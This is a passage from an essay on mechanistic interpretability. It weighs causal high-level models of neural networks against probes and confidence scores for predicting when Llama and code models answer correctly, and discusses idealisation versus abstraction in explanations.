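- A confidence score is based on the probability that Llama assigns to the words of its answer.
- An ordinary probe is a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by looking at Llama's activations. Nobody checks whether Llama uses those activations to produce its answer.
- Counterfactual simulation begins by locating a high-level variable with distributed alignment search. It copies the variable's value from the new input into runs on familiar inputs that Llama answers correctly. If the outputs change as the high-level model predicts, Llama has probably computed the variable in the usual way, and its answer to the new input is probably right.

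Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. For confidence scores and probes, the table shows whichever version did best in each row.

| Change to the task | Llama's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
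| Prices: different currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who received the object: names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts about cities: different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exams: distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction: rephrased | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by about 14% over earlier methods. Its advantage was mainly on unfamiliar inputs. On the original price questions, an ordinary probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, but the probe's score fell far more when the currency changed.

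The high-level models in this experiment were inexact, and some were very incomplete. The one for exams describes only the multiple-choice format, not law or algebra, yet it still helped a little. This is good evidence that an imperfect high-level model can be useful beyond the inputs on which researchers tested it.

It is weaker evidence for preferring M to M*, because the experiment didn't include amended models that fitted Llama exactly. M also wasn't enough to make these forecasts. A high-level model that solves the task predicts only that Llama will always be right, but Llama was right just 71% of the time when the researchers rephrased the texts about who received an object. They needed Llama's activations on each new input to forecast which answers would be wrong.

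Huang and colleagues found that a better fit, measured by interchange intervention accuracy, generally came with better forecasts of whether the model's output was right, but not once that accuracy was close to 100%. Some variables in the early layers had strong effects on the output but didn't predict well whether it was right. Llama probably computes these variables easily, whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

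#### A follow-up with computer programs

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, adapted these methods to programming. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then answered "yes" or "no" to whether each program was correct. The high-level model has one internal variable, which represents the language model's verdict. The researchers tried to predict which verdicts were right, using methods trained on programs in one programming language and tested on programs in another.

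For Qwen, a classifier that used only the part of the internal state carrying the verdict scored 0.73, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe and 0.64 for confidence. For gpt-oss, the causal methods had no significant advantage. None of the methods worked reliably on a different collection of problems. When the trained methods for Qwen were trained on algorithmic puzzles and tested on practical programming tasks, they all did slightly worse than guessing.

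The results for gpt-oss also show that a variable can control the verdict almost perfectly and still be nearly useless for forecasting whether the verdict is right. At layers where the fit was close, with 91% to 95% of interchange interventions working, the forecasts scored only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than forecasts from a randomly chosen part of the state. They scored 0.56 to 0.68 at layers where only 54% to 64% of the interventions worked.

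### Prediction without the right mechanism

A model can also predict well without describing how a network works. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. A network could learn to check either that there were as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules agree on every training example but disagree on a string like ")(", which has one bracket of each kind in the wrong order.

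The researchers looked at each network's attention, which is how much it drew on each bracket when deciding on an answer. In some networks, this depended on whether closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones by that point in the string. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. But when the researchers disabled the components that produced this attention pattern, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule. The pattern was a good sign of which rule a network would follow, even where it worked against that rule.

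Li, Kaufmann and colleagues accept this. They call their aim instrumentalist, meaning they judge a scientific model by its predictions and not by whether the things it describes are real. Someone could defend M in the same way, but could then no longer claim that M is how the network works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a stricter standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that an explanation is faithful to a network only to the extent that its intermediate steps, not just its outputs, match the network's. By this standard M* is better than M, because M gives the wrong intermediate value for (0, 1). They also think good explanations compress what they explain, but add that compression alone (as in a zip file) doesn't produce understanding.

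Yet a model that fits exactly on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. Some of the bracket networks classified nearly all familiar strings correctly, but on new strings they just answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one. They must have been doing something else on the familiar strings, because this shortcut would have misclassified half of the incorrectly bracketed ones. If M* is exact only over the inputs tested so far, its fit doesn't show that it will do better than M on new ones.

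### Leaving something out and getting something wrong

Where M* is exact, we can use it to answer more questions than M about what would happen if things were different. In circuit 1, it gives the right result for the quarter of interchange interventions on B2 that M gets wrong. It is also right wherever M is right, so M has no advantage by this measure.

Leaving out a detail can make an explanation more informative, as long as the broader claim is true. "The pigeon pecks if the target is red" covers more cases than "the pigeon pecks if the target is scarlet". This defence doesn't apply to M, which makes a false prediction about the pair (0, 1) instead of leaving it out. Philosophers call this idealisation, as when physicists treat a surface as frictionless, and distinguish it from abstraction, which only omits detail.

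The philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that an idealisation, though false, can help people understand a causal pattern that a more accurate account would obscure. Which pattern they need depends on their purposes. Geiger and colleagues likewise hold that a good explanation suits the goals and limitations of the people who use it. Someone who wants to know how a network can compare relations at all may learn more from M, because the exception in M* is a distraction, but anyone who has to rely on the network's answers needs M*.

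Carl Craver, who defends explanations in terms of mechanisms, treats leaving out detail as more of a practical matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that more detail always makes an explanation better. An ideally complete explanation would often be too unwieldy to use, so scientists have good reason to leave details out.

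Some defenders of mechanistic explanation add that a detail is relevant only if it bears on the particular contrast we want to explain. Suppose we ask why circuit 1 answered "yes" and not "no" to the input 1, 1, 0, 0. The exception doesn't matter here, so M and M* give the same explanation. If we ask the same question about 1, 1, 0, 1, only M* explains the output, because M predicts a "no". M is therefore sometimes as good as M* at explaining what this one circuit does, but never better, although it may be easier to use.

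This seems right for a single circuit, but people often want to explain something broader, such as how a range of similar networks do a task. M can then be the better explanation even though it is in some way false of each network.

### Better, but not necessarily autonomous

If so, a good explanation doesn't have to be exact, and a high-level explanation isn't undermined just because another model fits the network better. But it doesn't follow that M is autonomous. M could be simple, widely applicable and a good standard for identifying errors even if low-level detail still mattered once we knew the high-level facts.

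M has these advantages equally in explaining circuit 1, where it has only a rule error, and circuit 2, where it has a grain error. Appealing to misrepresentation doesn't help with the grain error. Given the input 0, 1, 1, 1, circuit 2 enters a state that correctly represents the second pair as matching, but it still gives the wrong answer. To explain why, we have to say which state it entered.

The high-level models of Llama helped researchers predict its mistakes, but only when combined with its activations on each new input. This success is a reason to value such models, but it gives us no reason to think we can ignore the network's lower-level computation.
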